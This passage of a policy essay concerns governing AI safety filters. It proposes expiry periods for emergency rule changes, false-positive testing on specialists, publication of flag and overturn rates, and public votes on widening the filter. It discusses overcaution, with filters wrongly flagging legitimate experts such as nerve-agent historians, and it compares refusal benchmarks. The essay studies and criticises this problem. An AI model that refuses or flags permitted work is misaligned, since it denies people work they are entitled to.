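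Emergency changes should expire much sooner, perhaps after 90 days. To keep one, the rule-maker would have to repeat the test on specialists and show that the wider predicate still meets the old limit, or persuade the legislature to accept a looser one. Ninety days is long enough for that test. A hundred specialists would normally receive about one false positive a day from the narrow predicate, or 30 a month. If a change doubled that rate, they would expect 60 a month, an increase very unlikely to be chance.

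Published error rates are useful only if their definitions stay fixed. Fable 5.1's filter steps in less often partly because Anthropic now permits searches for software vulnerabilities, so some of the improvement comes from a change in what the company forbids. SecureBio does better in this respect with the public tracker introduced in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which shows how often models refuse the dangerous questions and answer the harmless ones. Rankings can mislead more easily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its model second of 13 at refusing the dangerous questions, with 64.6 per cent, but at least sixteen of the 52 models tested by Marshall and colleagues had scored higher.

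A regime should publish the number of flags in each profession, the share that reviewers overturned, and how long the reviews took. In a tiny profession, these figures could identify the person who was flagged. Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models protects privacy by leaving out groups below a minimum size, and as a result it left out the model's rare strong negative reactions. The same protection would hide mistaken flags against the 200 nerve-agent historians, so the regime should combine several years of their figures instead of dropping them.

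Someone also has to decide who may amend the predicate. Anthropic rewrote its own biology rules after asking experts for comments, and it worked with the government on the June change to the cybersecurity filter. Users had no vote in either case. Giving digital persons a vote would not protect the specialists, since nearly all the voters would be from outside the specialty. Letting the specialists decide would give them too much power, since they have interests of their own, as LatchBio does.

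A legislature could define the harm, and a technical body could then narrow the predicate whenever tests showed that a narrower version would spare legitimate thinkers without missing many more violations. Widening the predicate should require a public vote, and any affected profession should be able to delay that vote until independent testers had run the predicate on samples from its members. If the predicate is secret, the testers would have to see it, and everyone else could check only that the version in force was the one tested.
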